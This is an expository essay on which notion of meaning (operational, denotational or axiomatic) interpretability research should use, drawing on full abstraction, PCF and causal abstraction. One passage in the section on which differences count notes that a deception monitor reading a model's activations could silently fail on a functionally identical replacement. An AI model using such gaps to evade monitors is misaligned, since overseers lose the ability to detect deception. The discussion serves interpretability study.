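# Which notion of meaning interpretability should seek in AI models

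## Three ways to say what a program means, and why they bear on neural networks

In computer science, the semantics of a programming language describes what its programs mean, while its syntax determines only which strings of symbols count as programs and how each one breaks down into parts. There are three main ways to give a semantics. Operational semantics explains a program by the steps a machine takes when it runs the program. Denotational semantics assigns the program a mathematical object, usually a function, built from the meanings of the program's parts. Axiomatic semantics gives the properties that one can prove about the program. UT Austin's *Lecture 2* (2024), from a course on programming languages, presents all three and says that none is the right one, since each has strengths and a formal definition of a language often mixes them.

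Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI models. Its researchers also ask what a network, or part of one, means or computes. They face the same choice, often without naming it, between the steps a network takes, the function it computes and the guarantees that hold for it. Two networks can match on one of these and differ on another, so the choice matters. We can see how with two very small programs.

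### The steps each program takes

The programs `y := x + x` and `y := 2 * x` differ in syntax, since one uses a plus sign and the other uses a times sign and a `2`. In both, `:=` means "work out the value on the right and store it in the variable on the left". Each program's effect depends on the program state, a record of the value each variable holds at a given moment, such as x is 3 and y is 5.

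Plotkin (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, a reprint of lecture notes from 1981, treats a running program as a transition system, which is a set of configurations and a relation linking each one to those that may follow it. Each configuration is a snapshot of the whole machine. One of Plotkin's examples is a machine with two stacks and a memory that holds the state. The control stack holds the program text still to be processed, and the value stack holds partial results. When a variable reaches the top of the control stack, the machine copies its value onto the value stack. It moves a numeral across unchanged. An operator such as `+` replaces the top two values on the value stack with the result. With x equal to 3, the programs run as follows; each cell shows the value stack before the bar and the control stack after it.

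| Step | `y := x + x` | `y := 2 * x` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty / `y := x + x` | empty / `y := 2 * x` |
| 1 | `y` / `x + x`, `:=` | `y` / `2 * x`, `:=` |
| 2 | `y` / `x`, `x`, `+`, `:=` | `y` / `2`, `x`, `*`, `:=` |
| 3 | `3`, `y` / `x`, `+`, `:=` | `2`, `y` / `x`, `*`, `:=` |
| 4 | `3`, `3`, `y` / `+`, `:=` | `3`, `2`, `y` / `*`, `:=` |
| 5 | `6`, `y` / `:=` | `6`, `y` / `:=` |
| 6 | empty / empty; y is now 6 | empty / empty; y is now 6 |

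Both runs take six steps and leave the same memory behind. On the way, `y := x + x` looks x up twice and adds, while `y := 2 * x` looks x up once and multiplies. Operationally, then, the programs have different meanings. (Plotkin offers the stack machine only as a warm-up and finds it a little indirect. The structural semantics of the title does without the stacks and derives the transitions of a phrase from the transitions of its parts.)

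How different the programs look depends on the size of the step. Plotkin points out that one transition may turn out to be many on closer inspection, and he makes choosing steps of a suitable size part of the method. *Styles of semantics*, a short comparison of the three approaches, uses much larger steps, with rules that relate the memory state in which a statement starts to the one in which it finishes. If we record only those two states, each doubling program makes a single transition from a memory where x is 3 to one where x is 3 and y is 6, and we can no longer tell adding from multiplying. Plotkin also separates a system's internal behaviour, which is the sum of its transitions, from its external behaviour, because many transitions have no effect detectable from outside. External behaviour can often be sensibly defined in more than one way.

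### The function both programs compute

Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, start from the difference between numerals and numbers. "2+2", "4" and "1+(1+(1+1))" are three expressions for one number, and explaining why they are equivalent is, for Scott and Strachey, a job for semantics. Their worked example is binary notation. Write ⟦e⟧ for the denotation of an expression e, meaning the mathematical object that e stands for, and let ν be any binary numeral. Four equations cover the whole language:

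⟦0⟧ = 0  ⟦1⟧ = 1  ⟦ν0⟧ = 2·⟦ν⟧  ⟦ν1⟧ = 2·⟦ν⟧ + 1

So ⟦101⟧ = 2·⟦10⟧ + 1 = 2·(2·⟦1⟧) + 1 = 5. The numeral 0101 is a different string but also denotes 5. The equations are compositional, in that the meaning of the whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

Commands get the same treatment, except that a command denotes a function from the state before it runs to the state after. Let s be a state, s(x) the value of x in that state, and s[y ↦ n] the state that results from setting y to n and leaving everything else alone. The rule for assignment in UT Austin's notes then gives

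⟦`y := x + x`⟧(s) = s[y ↦ s(x) + s(x)]

⟦`y := 2 * x`⟧(s) = s[y ↦ 2·s(x)]

and since n + n = 2n for every number n, the right-hand sides agree for every s. Scott and Strachey are strict about what follows. Functions that give the same values for the same arguments are one function, however differently people may have written them down. The two programs therefore have the same denotation.

Denotational semantics is useful because it is compositional, meaning that it builds the meaning of a program from the meanings of its parts. A sequence of commands, for example, denotes the function of the first command followed by the function of the next. A programmer can therefore swap `y := x + x` for `y := 2 * x` inside a long program and know, without reading the rest, that the program still denotes what it did before. Loops are harder to define because the obvious equation for a `while` loop defines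 the loop's meaning in terms of itself, and such an equation may have no solution. Scott and Strachey add an extra element, ⊥, to stand for "undefined", rank functions by how much they define, and take the least-defined function that satisfies the equation. A loop that never ends then denotes the function whose value is always ⊥.

The scheme deliberately leaves open what a state contains. If a state contains only the values of x and y, the doubling programs denote the same function, but if it also includes a counter for multiplications, they denote different functions. So a denotation, though abstract, still depends on someone's decision about which effects to record.

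### What one can prove of both

The axiomatic approach goes back to Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). Floyd attached to each arrow of a flowchart a proposition that must be true whenever control passes along that arrow. For each type of command, he gave a rule for checking whether the proposition before the command guarantees the one after it. He proposed that such rules could define a language without reference to any machine that runs it. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) applied the idea to program text instead of flowcharts. Its basic statement, now called a Hoare triple and usually written {A} P {B}, means that if A is true before the program P starts, B will be true when P finishes.

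Hoare's axiom for assignment works backwards. To make sure of some assertion about y after `y := x + x`, take the assertion, write x + x wherever it has y, and require the result to hold beforehand. For "y is even" this gives "x + x is even", which is true whenever x is an integer. Another of Hoare's rules allows a stronger starting condition in place of a weaker one, so

{x is an integer} `y := x + x` {y is even}

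is a theorem. The same two moves prove it for `y := 2 * x`.

They also prove it for `y := 0`, so a single triple can hold for programs that compute different things. A stricter triple, such as {x = n} P {y = 2n}, holds for both doubling programs but not for `y := 0`. A program's full axiomatic meaning is the set of all true claims of this kind about it, and that can be enough to show that two programs are equivalent. Floyd shows, for example, that `c := c + 1; a := 3c − 1` and `a := 3c + 2; c := c + 1` have the same verification condition, although they make their assignments in opposite orders.

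Hoare's triples do not guarantee that a program will finish. A program that loops forever trivially satisfies {x is an integer} P {y is even}, because it never stops with y odd. Floyd proved termination separately, by attaching to each point of the program a quantity that must decrease at every step and cannot decrease forever. *Styles of semantics* builds termination into the triple. The proofs also depend on the arithmetic they assume. Hoare considers a toy machine whose largest number is 3, and one of the ways he lists to handle overflow is to replace any larger result with that maximum. On that machine, x = 2 gives y = 3, so both doubling programs violate the guarantee that y is even.

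For simple programs like these, the steps determine the function, and the function determines which triples hold. To get the function from the steps, you keep only the start and the end. But you cannot tell from the doubling function whether a machine added or multiplied, and you cannot tell from "y is even" that anything was doubled. Each move from steps to function to a chosen property discards information, so more programs count as equivalent.

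### Neural networks as programs nobody wrote

A neural network is a sort of program. It takes in a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. When the trained network runs, the weights stay fixed and the activations change with every input, so the weights correspond to the program text and the activations to the program state. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a whole language model as a function that takes a string of symbols and returns one number for each symbol in the alphabet. Those numbers determine how likely each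 symbol is to come next.

Anyone with access to the weights can record every step of a run. This record gives an operational semantics at the finest grain, but it is nearly useless because it consists of billions of multiplications and additions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) similarly argues that, without further interpretation, one can only point to the network's vectors and call them its representations, and point to the complete run and call it the algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks inside networks, seek a more useful description. They compare their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has only the machine code and wants something a person can read. They look for the internal features a model has learned, and for circuits, which are small subnetworks that carry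 out a particular behaviour.

Plotkin's remark about step size matters here because a programming language has a grammar that divides every program into parts, while a network has no such division beyond its layers and neurons. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several candidates for the basic unit. One is the single neuron, although many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Another is a direction in the space of activations, a weighted combination of neurons whose value rises and falls with some property. The most common at present is an element of a dictionary that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns from the activations, on the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The paper treats the ambiguity as a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The ambiguity is also the weakest point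 in the analogy with programs, because a compositional semantics builds the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts.

Some researchers use this apparatus for neural networks anyway. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats a network's components as syntax and uses the brackets ⟦·⟧ for the map from each component to the function it has learned. It warns that components with identical semantics might receive different, misleading explanations because of superficial differences in structure. For example, an analyst might report that one component "adds its input to itself" and another "multiplies its input by two", although both compute the same function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* accepts that the input-output function is a sufficient description of what a model does, but holds that interpretability requires the process that computes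 it. The first paper's warning is therefore sound only for analysts who want to know the function, because those who want to know the process would lose information by treating adding and multiplying as the same finding.

Cognitive science has a similar division in the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which Davies and Khakzar apply to neural networks. The computational level describes the transformation from inputs to outputs that a system is meant to achieve. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents those inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level describes the physical or software medium. The computational level roughly matches the function in denotational semantics, and the algorithmic level roughly matches operational steps of a well-chosen size. The match is loose because Marr's computational level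 includes a goal, while a denotation records only what the program computes, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Two questions about meaning

So far we have treated the network as the program and asked what its own computation means. People who ask what an AI model "means" or "understands" are often asking instead whether its activations stand for what the expressions it reads and writes denote. For a language model, some of these expressions are code, and some may be commands that change things in the world. What they denote does not depend on the model. For example, after the model has read `x := 3; y := x + x`, does anything in its activations stand for the value 6, or for the fact that y is double x?

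An answer to one question need not answer the other. Suppose the model goes on to write, correctly, that y is 6. It may have computed the value, or it may have seen that line so often in training that it learned to follow it with 6. Its output on this text is consistent with both explanations, and even a complete table of its outputs on every possible text would not show what any particular activation stands for. Conversely, a researcher might find an activation that accurately tracks the value of y and still not know how the network arrives at that value.

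Davies and Khakzar similarly distinguish algorithmic interpretation, which studies what operations a model performs, from semantic interpretation, which studies what properties it represents. Algorithmic interpretation belongs with the question about the network's own computation. Semantic interpretation is broader than the question about denotations. In one of their examples, a probe, which is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, labels the part of speech of each word in "The cat meows for dinner". Parts of speech belong to the form of the sentence, so the probe could score perfectly on a model that represents nothing about cats or hunger. Similarly, a model could represent the text of a command to delete a file without representing the consequence that the file is then gone.

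Researchers may also be able to measure and change an internal state reliably without knowing what it represents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a hypothetical property that researchers can detect, locate, measure and alter, with regular effects on the model's later behavior, even though they cannot yet say in human concepts what distinction it marks. In the terms used here, they would know much about its role in the network's steps without knowing what it stands for.

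### Which differences count

Which programs count as the same depends on the notion of meaning. Suppose a company replaces a model with one that is cheaper to run and gives identical outputs on every input. The two models are the same if we compare only the functions they compute, and no user could tell that anything had changed. But they may compute those outputs through different steps, in which case a safety monitor that reads the original's activations for signs of deception could fail on the replacement without anyone noticing. If we compare models only by whether they meet a single guarantee, such as never printing a password, the original counts as the same as a vast number of other models, including one that prints nothing.

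Internal states raise the same issue. At step 4 of the table, one machine is about to add 3 and 3, while the other is about to multiply 3 by 2. We can treat these as the same state if we care only about the output, but not if we want to know how the machine computes it. If a language model reads the two doubling programs and represents what code does, its activations for both should have something in common, alongside whatever records the difference in spelling. Whether a difference should count depends on who is looking and what they can see. An assignment of meanings is fully abstract when it separates exactly the programs that such an observer could tell apart.

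## Full abstraction: when meaning matches observable behaviour exactly

Two fragments of code can behave alike when each runs alone but differently inside a larger program, because the surrounding code may depend on something that running them alone does not reveal. Computer scientists therefore compare fragments by putting each into the same context. A context, written C[·], is a program with a gap in it, and C[e] is the complete program made by filling the gap with the fragment e. For example, if C[·] is `x := 3; [·]; print y`, the doubling programs `y := x + x` and `y := 2 * x` both make it print 6.

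Write p ⇓ v for "the complete program p finishes and returns the value v". Two fragments e and e′ are observationally equivalent, written e ≃ e′, if for every context C and every value v

C[e] ⇓ v exactly when C[e′] ⇓ v

The words "every context" matter because two fragments that look the same when run alone can behave differently inside a larger program. Suppose all variables start at 0 and the observer sees only the final value of x. Run alone, `x := 1` and `x := 1; y := 1` both give 1. In the context `[·]; x := y`, the shorter fragment gives 0 and the longer one gives 1.

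The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017) follows the computer scientist Robin Milner, who in 1975 treated a context as a possible environment of a computing system, whether hardware or software. Milner's principle was that a system's overt behaviour is its whole meaning. He later wrote that two systems are indistinguishable "if we cannot tell them apart without pulling them apart". Interpretability researchers also study the internals of systems, so this cannot be their only standard, but it makes precise the claim that no user could notice a difference.

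### Merging too much and splitting too much

Observational equivalence comes from running programs. A denotational semantics offers another way to compare fragments, by checking whether they have the same denotation. The semantics is fully abstract when the two comparisons always agree:

⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧ exactly when e ≃ e′

A semantics can fail to be fully abstract in two ways. It merges too much if it gives the same denotation to fragments that some context can separate. If we record only whether y ends up odd or even, `y := x + x` and `y := 0` have the same denotation, although printing y distinguishes them whenever x is not 0. A semantics splits too much if it gives different denotations to fragments that no context can separate, as happens with the doubling programs if we add to the program state a multiplication counter that no program can read.

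An engineer who relies on a semantics that gives the same meaning to programs that behave differently may swap in code that does something else. Giving different meanings to programs that behave the same is safer, but a system that uses such a semantics to prove things about programs may be unable to prove an equivalence that is fairly easy to see from how the programs run, and its proofs that two programs differ may be wrong (Plotkin, 1977).

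Two conditions together prevent a semantics from merging too much. One is compositionality, which for contexts means that if ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧, then ⟦C[e]⟧ = ⟦C[e′]⟧ for every C. The other is adequacy, which means that the denotation of a complete program correctly predicts its result:

p ⇓ v exactly when ⟦p⟧ = ⟦v⟧

Suppose that ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧ and that C[e] ⇓ v. By adequacy, ⟦C[e]⟧ = ⟦v⟧. By compositionality, ⟦C[e′]⟧ = ⟦C[e]⟧, so ⟦C[e′]⟧ = ⟦v⟧. By adequacy in the other direction, C[e′] ⇓ v. The same argument works with e and e′ exchanged, so e ≃ e′.

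The same argument does not prove the converse, that e ≃ e′ implies ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧. If e ≃ e′, then by adequacy C[e] and C[e′] have the same denotation whenever they finish. But compositionality only lets us infer that wholes are equal when their parts are, so we can't conclude that ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧. The denotation of a part may contain detail that every complete program discards, as with the counter nobody can read. An account of a neural network's components can have the same defect, predicting every output correctly while distinguishing between components in ways that never affect an output.

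### Two terms that no program can tell apart

The classic case of splitting too much concerns PCF, a small programming language that Plotkin based on a logic by Dana Scott. PCF has whole numbers, the truth values tt and ff, a test for zero, `if … then … else`, recursion, and functions that can take other functions as arguments. A complete program either returns a number or truth value or runs forever, and the observer sees only this outcome. Ω stands for a program that runs forever.

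Scott's model of PCF adds the undefined element ⊥ to the numbers and to the truth values, and Ω denotes ⊥. A function in PCF denotes a continuous function, which means that more information about the input can add to what we know of the output but never contradict it, and that any finite amount of information about the output requires only a finite amount about the input. Any function a computer can calculate should meet these conditions. Plotkin proved that the model is adequate.

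The problem arises with "or". In PCF we can define "x or y" as `if x then tt else y`, which evaluates x first. If x is tt, the result is tt even when y is Ω, but if x is Ω, the program never finishes, even when y is tt. Parallel or instead gives tt if either argument is tt, even when the other is Ω. The table's rows give the left argument and its columns the right.

| Parallel or | tt | ff | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
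| **tt** | tt | tt | tt |
| **ff** | tt | ff | ⊥ |
| **⊥** | tt | ⊥ | ⊥ |

A computer could calculate this by alternating between the two arguments, one step at a time, and stopping as soon as either evaluated to tt. Parallel or is continuous, so Scott's model includes it. But PCF evaluates one thing at a time and cannot switch to the other argument before finishing the first, so no PCF program computes parallel or.

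Plotkin used this to construct a pair of terms that test whether their argument is parallel or. Each takes a function f of two truth values. For i = 0 and i = 1, let

Tᵢ(f) = if f(tt, Ω) then (if f(Ω, tt) then (if f(ff, ff) then Ω else i) else Ω) else Ω

So Tᵢ returns i if f(tt, Ω) and f(Ω, tt) are both tt and f(ff, ff) is ff. Otherwise it runs forever. T₀ and T₁ differ only in the number they return after all three checks succeed. Here is what happens for four choices of f:

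| f(x, y) | f(tt, Ω) | f(Ω, tt) | f(ff, ff) | Tᵢ(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always tt | tt | tt | tt | runs forever |
| `if x then tt else y` | tt | runs forever | ff | runs forever |
| `if y then tt else x` | runs forever | tt | ff | runs forever |
| parallel or | tt | tt | ff | returns i |

Of the four functions, only parallel or passes every check, and it is the only one that PCF cannot express. No other PCF function passes them all either. If f evaluates either of its arguments, it must evaluate one of them first, and which one cannot depend on their values, because neither has been evaluated yet. If it starts with the left argument, f(Ω, tt) runs forever, and if it starts with the right one, f(tt, Ω) does. A PCF function that returns tt on both calls must therefore ignore its arguments, so it also returns tt on f(ff, ff) and fails the last check.

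Besides applying Tᵢ directly to a function, a context might pass it to other functions and use it much later. Plotkin covers these cases with his activity lemma, which tracks the part of a program currently being evaluated. To return different values with T₀ and T₁, a context must at some point apply the term to a function f and get a number back, which never happens. Hence T₀ ≃ T₁. In Scott's model, however, ⟦T₀⟧ and ⟦T₁⟧ are functions that can take parallel or as an argument. Given that argument, ⟦T₀⟧ returns 0 and ⟦T₁⟧ returns 1, so the denotations differ.

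The problem also arises in other languages and other versions of the model. Plotkin notes that similar examples exist in ALGOL 60, a language people used in practice. He also tried two variants of Scott's model, one of which adds a value that no program ever returns, ordered above all the numbers. Both variants are adequate, but the same pair of terms shows that neither is fully abstract.

### Enlarging the language

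One way to remove the mismatch is to change PCF and keep the model. Plotkin did this by adding a parallel conditional, which works like an ordinary `if` except that when both branches return the same value, it returns that value without waiting for the test to finish. Parallel or can then be defined as `if x then tt else y`, using the parallel `if`. When y is tt, both branches return tt, so the result is tt even if x never finishes.

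In the larger language, a context can apply the term in its gap to parallel or. This context returns 0 for T₀ and 1 for T₁, so the two terms are no longer observationally equivalent. Plotkin proved that Scott's model is fully abstract for the larger language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding parallel or alone is enough.

Only the set of contexts has changed, not the two terms or their denotations. The same model can therefore match observable behaviour exactly in one language, but in another give different meanings to terms that behave the same in every context. This repair is elegant, but it is little use to someone who must reason about an existing language and cannot add features to it.

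### Shrinking the model

The alternative is to keep PCF as it is and remove from the model the functions that PCF cannot compute, which Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria (2014) call "junk" in *Full Abstraction for PCF*. Milner showed in 1977 that PCF has exactly one fully abstract model among those that, like Scott's, are continuous and order functions by comparing their values at each argument. He and Plotkin also showed that a model of this kind is fully abstract exactly when each of its finite elements (roughly, those containing a finite amount of information) is the denotation of some PCF term.

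Milner built this model out of PCF itself. He took all the self-contained terms of the language, treated observationally equivalent terms as a single element, and added the limits that recursion needs. The core of this construction works for any language. If we define ⟦e⟧ as the set of all fragments observationally equivalent to e, then ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧ exactly when e ≃ e′, so full abstraction follows directly from the definition.

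We also learn nothing from this definition, because to find out whether T₀ and T₁ have the same denotation, we would first need to know whether some context separates them, which is what we hoped to learn from the denotation. We could likewise define the meaning of a network's hidden state as the set of all states that lead to the same future outputs. This would match the observable behaviour exactly, but unless we could describe these sets in some other way, we would not learn what distinguishes them or how the network uses the difference.

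In *full abstraction*, Meyer (1988) forwarded to a mailing list a message in which the computer scientist Matthias Felleisen asked whether the whole subject might be "a red herring". Felleisen argued that computer scientists care about operational equivalence, and that mathematics for its own sake is irrelevant to them. This is a fair complaint about a model that only restates the equivalence, but an independent model can save work. Proving directly that e ≃ e′ requires dealing with infinitely many contexts, whereas with the independent model one can work out two denotations and compare them.

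The same concern applies when researchers use full abstraction to judge a translation between languages. A translation is fully abstract if two fragments are equivalent in the original language exactly when their translations are equivalent in the new one. In *Full abstraction for expressiveness*, Gorla and Nestmann (2014) aim to help readers judge the real benefits of such results. A result like this is worth little if the translator may choose what "equivalent" means in the new language, because the translator could then declare two translations equivalent whenever the originals are. An interpretability researcher who turns a network into a readable algorithm is also translating, and should set the standard for comparing algorithms before starting.

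Finding an independent description of the right model for PCF took until the 1990s. It is not enough to ban parallel or. Gérard Berry tried keeping only the stable functions, those for which each output can be traced to a unique smallest piece of the input. Parallel or is not stable, because when both arguments are tt, either one alone would account for the result. But consider the function of three truth values that returns tt on the inputs

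(tt, ff, ⊥)  (ff, ⊥, tt)  (⊥, tt, ff)

and on any input that fills in the gap in one of these, and is otherwise undefined. It is stable, since no two of the three patterns can hold at once. PCF still cannot compute it. A PCF program has to evaluate one of the three arguments first, and whichever it chooses, one of these inputs has ⊥ in that place.

The solution that Abramsky and colleagues found in 1993 represents a term by its possible exchanges with its context. Martin Hyland and Luke Ong reached very similar results independently at about the same time. The approach is called game semantics because it treats the term and the context as two players who take turns. For a function that adds 1 to a number, the exchange goes as follows:

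1. The context requests the output.
2. The term requests the input.
3. The context supplies a number n.
4. The term supplies n + 1.

A strategy specifies the term's move at each of its turns. We can combine the strategies for two functions that each add 1 by connecting the input request of one to the output of the other and hiding the moves between them. The result is a strategy that takes n to n + 2, so the semantics is compositional.

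No strategy computes parallel or. After a term requests one argument, it must wait for the context to supply it, so if the context never does, the term can't request the other. Two further rules limit strategies to what PCF can do. A player must answer the most recent open request first, and a strategy may choose its next move using only a limited part of the earlier exchange. Hyland and Ong proved that every finite strategy that obeys their version of these rules is the denotation of a PCF term, so the model contains no junk.

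Strategies distinguish some terms that are observationally equivalent. For example, two PCF terms can compute "or" by always evaluating both arguments, one starting with the left and the other with the right. No observer can tell them apart, but they request their arguments in different orders and so have different strategies. Abramsky and colleagues therefore take a quotient, treating strategies as the same when no test within the model distinguishes them. This resembles Milner's grouping of terms by behaviour, but the rules for both the strategies and the tests can be stated without mentioning the grammar of PCF. Abramsky and colleagues call the result the first syntax-independent description of the fully abstract model.

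### What tests and algorithms cannot settle

Even this description does not provide a method for deciding whether two terms are equivalent, and Ralph Loader proved that no such method exists. His result holds even for finitary PCF, a version of the language that has truth values but no numbers, although everything in Scott's model of it is finite. There are three possible truth values, counting ⊥, and eleven continuous functions from truth values to truth values. The counts grow very quickly for functions that take functions as arguments, but they remain finite. Given enough time, a computer could therefore check every case in the model, but by Loader's result this would not settle every question of equivalence.

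Two terms are observationally equivalent if they agree on all the arguments that PCF programs can supply, but Scott's model also contains arguments, such as parallel or, that no program can supply. An algorithm that could always tell these two kinds of argument apart could also decide equivalence, so by Loader's theorem no such algorithm exists. For any particular type of function, some finite list of tests would decide equivalence, but no general method can find that list.

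Achim Jung and Allen Stoughton proposed in 1993 that any real solution to the full abstraction problem should at least make the model of finitary PCF computable. Loader's theorem shows that no solution can meet this standard. Abramsky and colleagues conclude that the best available description is intensional, meaning that it captures something of how a term computes as well as what it computes.

Full PCF has numbers, so there is no longer a finite list of tests that can establish equivalence in general, though a single disagreement still refutes it. For example, a function that always returns 0 and one that returns 0 except on a single enormous input give the same results until that input is tried. Any finite set of finished runs calls a function on only finitely many inputs, and there is always another function that agrees on all of those and differs elsewhere. Some disagreements also cannot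 be observed in finite time. If one program returns 0 and the other runs forever, an observer still waiting for the second cannot tell whether it is merely slow.

The argument that T₀ ≃ T₁ covered every possible context. A set of test prompts for two AI models is a finite set of contexts, so matching answers show only that the models agree on those prompts. A language model with a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, but far too many to try them all.

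It may be possible to check one guarantee about a program even in a language where no algorithm can check equivalence. *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (2024) discusses reachability, the question of whether a program can ever arrive at a given point. Reachability is decidable for finitary PCF, and some fully automated verification tools rely on that fact. But it often becomes undecidable once the language has exceptions or changeable memory.

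Programs that draw random real numbers raise another obstacle. *On Feller Continuity and Full Abstraction* (Barthe, Crubillé and colleagues, 2022) studies a language for writing such programs. If programs can handle real numbers only through continuous functions, observational equivalence coincides with several other definitions of equivalence that are useful in proofs. Without that restriction, under most of those definitions, some programs are equivalent even though a context can tell them apart. Observational equivalence is also no longer measurable, so the standard tools of probability theory don't apply to it. Yet the restriction excludes ordinary operations, such as returning 1 if one real number is larger than another and 0 otherwise.

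### Who is looking, and with what

The parallel conditional is exotic, but common features also change which programs count as equivalent. Tzevelekos (2009) points out in *Full Abstraction for Nominal General References* that exceptions can distinguish two functions that always return 0, one of which evaluates its argument first while the other ignores it. If evaluating the argument raises an exception, the first function fails and the second still returns 0.

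Errors also expose the order of evaluation. The two earlier terms for "or" each evaluate both arguments, but one starts on the left and the other on the right. If the left argument produces error 1 and the right produces error 2, the first term returns error 1 and the second returns error 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older model of PCF whose elements are algorithms instead of functions, and it separates these two terms. The model is not fully abstract for PCF, because it separates terms that no PCF program can tell apart. With error values added, it is fully abstract for PCF extended with errors and control operators, which let a program jump out of the normal order of evaluation.

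Jaber and Murawski (2021), in *Complete trace models of state and control*, hold the programs fixed and vary the powers of the contexts that observe them. Some contexts can store functions in memory, while others can store only simple data such as numbers. Some can also use call/cc, a control operator that saves the current point in a run so that the program can return to it later. Three pairs of programs from the paper show how these powers affect whether a context can tell two programs apart.

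In the lock pair, each program has a private counter x, which starts at 0 and which the context can read but not change directly. Each also offers a function that takes some f from the context, sets a lock, calls f, increases x and releases the lock. Calls to this function do nothing while the lock is set. The first version adds 1 to the value x has after f returns. The second records x before calling f, then sets x to that recorded value plus 1. The two normally behave the same, because the lock prevents x from changing while f runs. But a context with both powers can save the point at which f returns, let the call finish, then jump back to that point and run the remaining steps again. The first version then increases x to 2, while the second sets it to 1 again.

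In the reset pair, one program sets a private variable x to 0, calls f, sets x to 1, calls f again and returns x. The other calls f twice and returns 1. A context can distinguish them by restarting the program during the second call to f, which resets x to 0, and then jumping back to the original run before the new run sets x to 1. The original run then returns 0. This requires call/cc but no stored functions.

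In the counter pair, one program counts upwards from 0 and reports x. The other counts downwards and reports −x.

| Pair | Neither power | Stored functions only | call/cc only | Both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent | different |
| Reset | equivalent | equivalent | different | different |
| Counter | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent |

Each power that an observing context lacks adds a rule that its moves in the game must obey. Jaber and Murawski show that a context without call/cc must answer requests in nested order, and that one without stored functions can use only part of what it received earlier in the exchange.

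What counts as an outcome also matters. Jaber and Murawski compare an observer who sees whether the program finishes with one who sees whether it reaches a marked error point. For contexts without call/cc, watching for the error point distinguishes strictly more programs. Plotkin's *Full Abstraction, Totality and PCF* asks whether Scott's model becomes fully abstract if we restrict both programs and observations to total ones, which, roughly, always give a result. It does not, because being total in operation differs from being total in the model. But for two terms that are total in both senses, equivalence in operation and equivalence in the model agree.

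No context in the table reveals whether the counter's memory holds 3 or −3, but anyone who can read the memory can tell. Interpretability researchers can likewise read a neural network's internal state, and they can also overwrite its activations in the middle of a run, which users typing prompts cannot do. For actions, we can similarly choose an observer who sees only the command or one who also sees what it changes.

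Researchers who study one component of a network also have to decide which contexts to allow. Suppose two components behave identically on all the activations that the rest of the network sends them, but differently on some others. They are interchangeable within that network, so a description that distinguishes them is too fine-grained, as Scott's model was because it included parallel or. The difference may become observable if someone overwrites the activations or moves the components to a different network.

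## Meaning as steps: the algorithm a network runs

On the operational reading, interpreting a network means finding the algorithm it carries out, in steps large enough for people to follow. Writing down a readable algorithm is easy for many tasks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) take up the harder question of when such an algorithm describes how a particular network works, rather than just producing the same answers.

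Causal abstraction is a precise account of what it means for a network to run an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match each of the algorithm's variables with a part of the network, so that changing the variable and changing the matching part always have corresponding effects.

### Swapping a value in the middle of a run

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. A person might first work out S = x + y and then add z. Suppose we think the network does the same, and that a certain group of neurons, call it L, holds S. We can test this with an interchange intervention:

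1. Run the network on a "source" input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L.
2. Run it again on a "base" input, (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6.
3. When this second run reaches L, overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones and let the run finish.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With S set to 4 + 5 = 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network also outputs 12, it has behaved as though L held x + y. Other outputs would favour other hypotheses.

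| What L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| nothing the output depends on | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

A single swap could give 12 by luck. The 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs of base and source, and the hypothesis about L requires the network and the algorithm to agree on all of them. Locating z requires a similar test. For larger networks, researchers try a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

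In general, let N be the network, A the algorithm, and τ a map that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. For an intervention i on the network, let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the algorithm. Then A abstracts N if, for every permitted i and every input x,

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_ω(i)(x)

where Nᵢ(x) is the complete set of activations that N reaches on x under the intervention. It makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

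We have to choose which interventions to permit, much as we choose the contexts for a program fragment. An interchange intervention only writes in activations that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this may be the more natural restriction for neural networks. The swaps still create combinations that no ordinary run contains, such as an L from one input beside a z from another. So an experimenter who uses them can see more than a user can, but less than someone who may write in any numbers.

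A probe gives weaker evidence, because it might read x + y from L with perfect accuracy even if nothing later in the network uses that information. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. They also tried swaps on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test right and partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm for the task. A simpler network got 46% right and did not match the algorithm at all.

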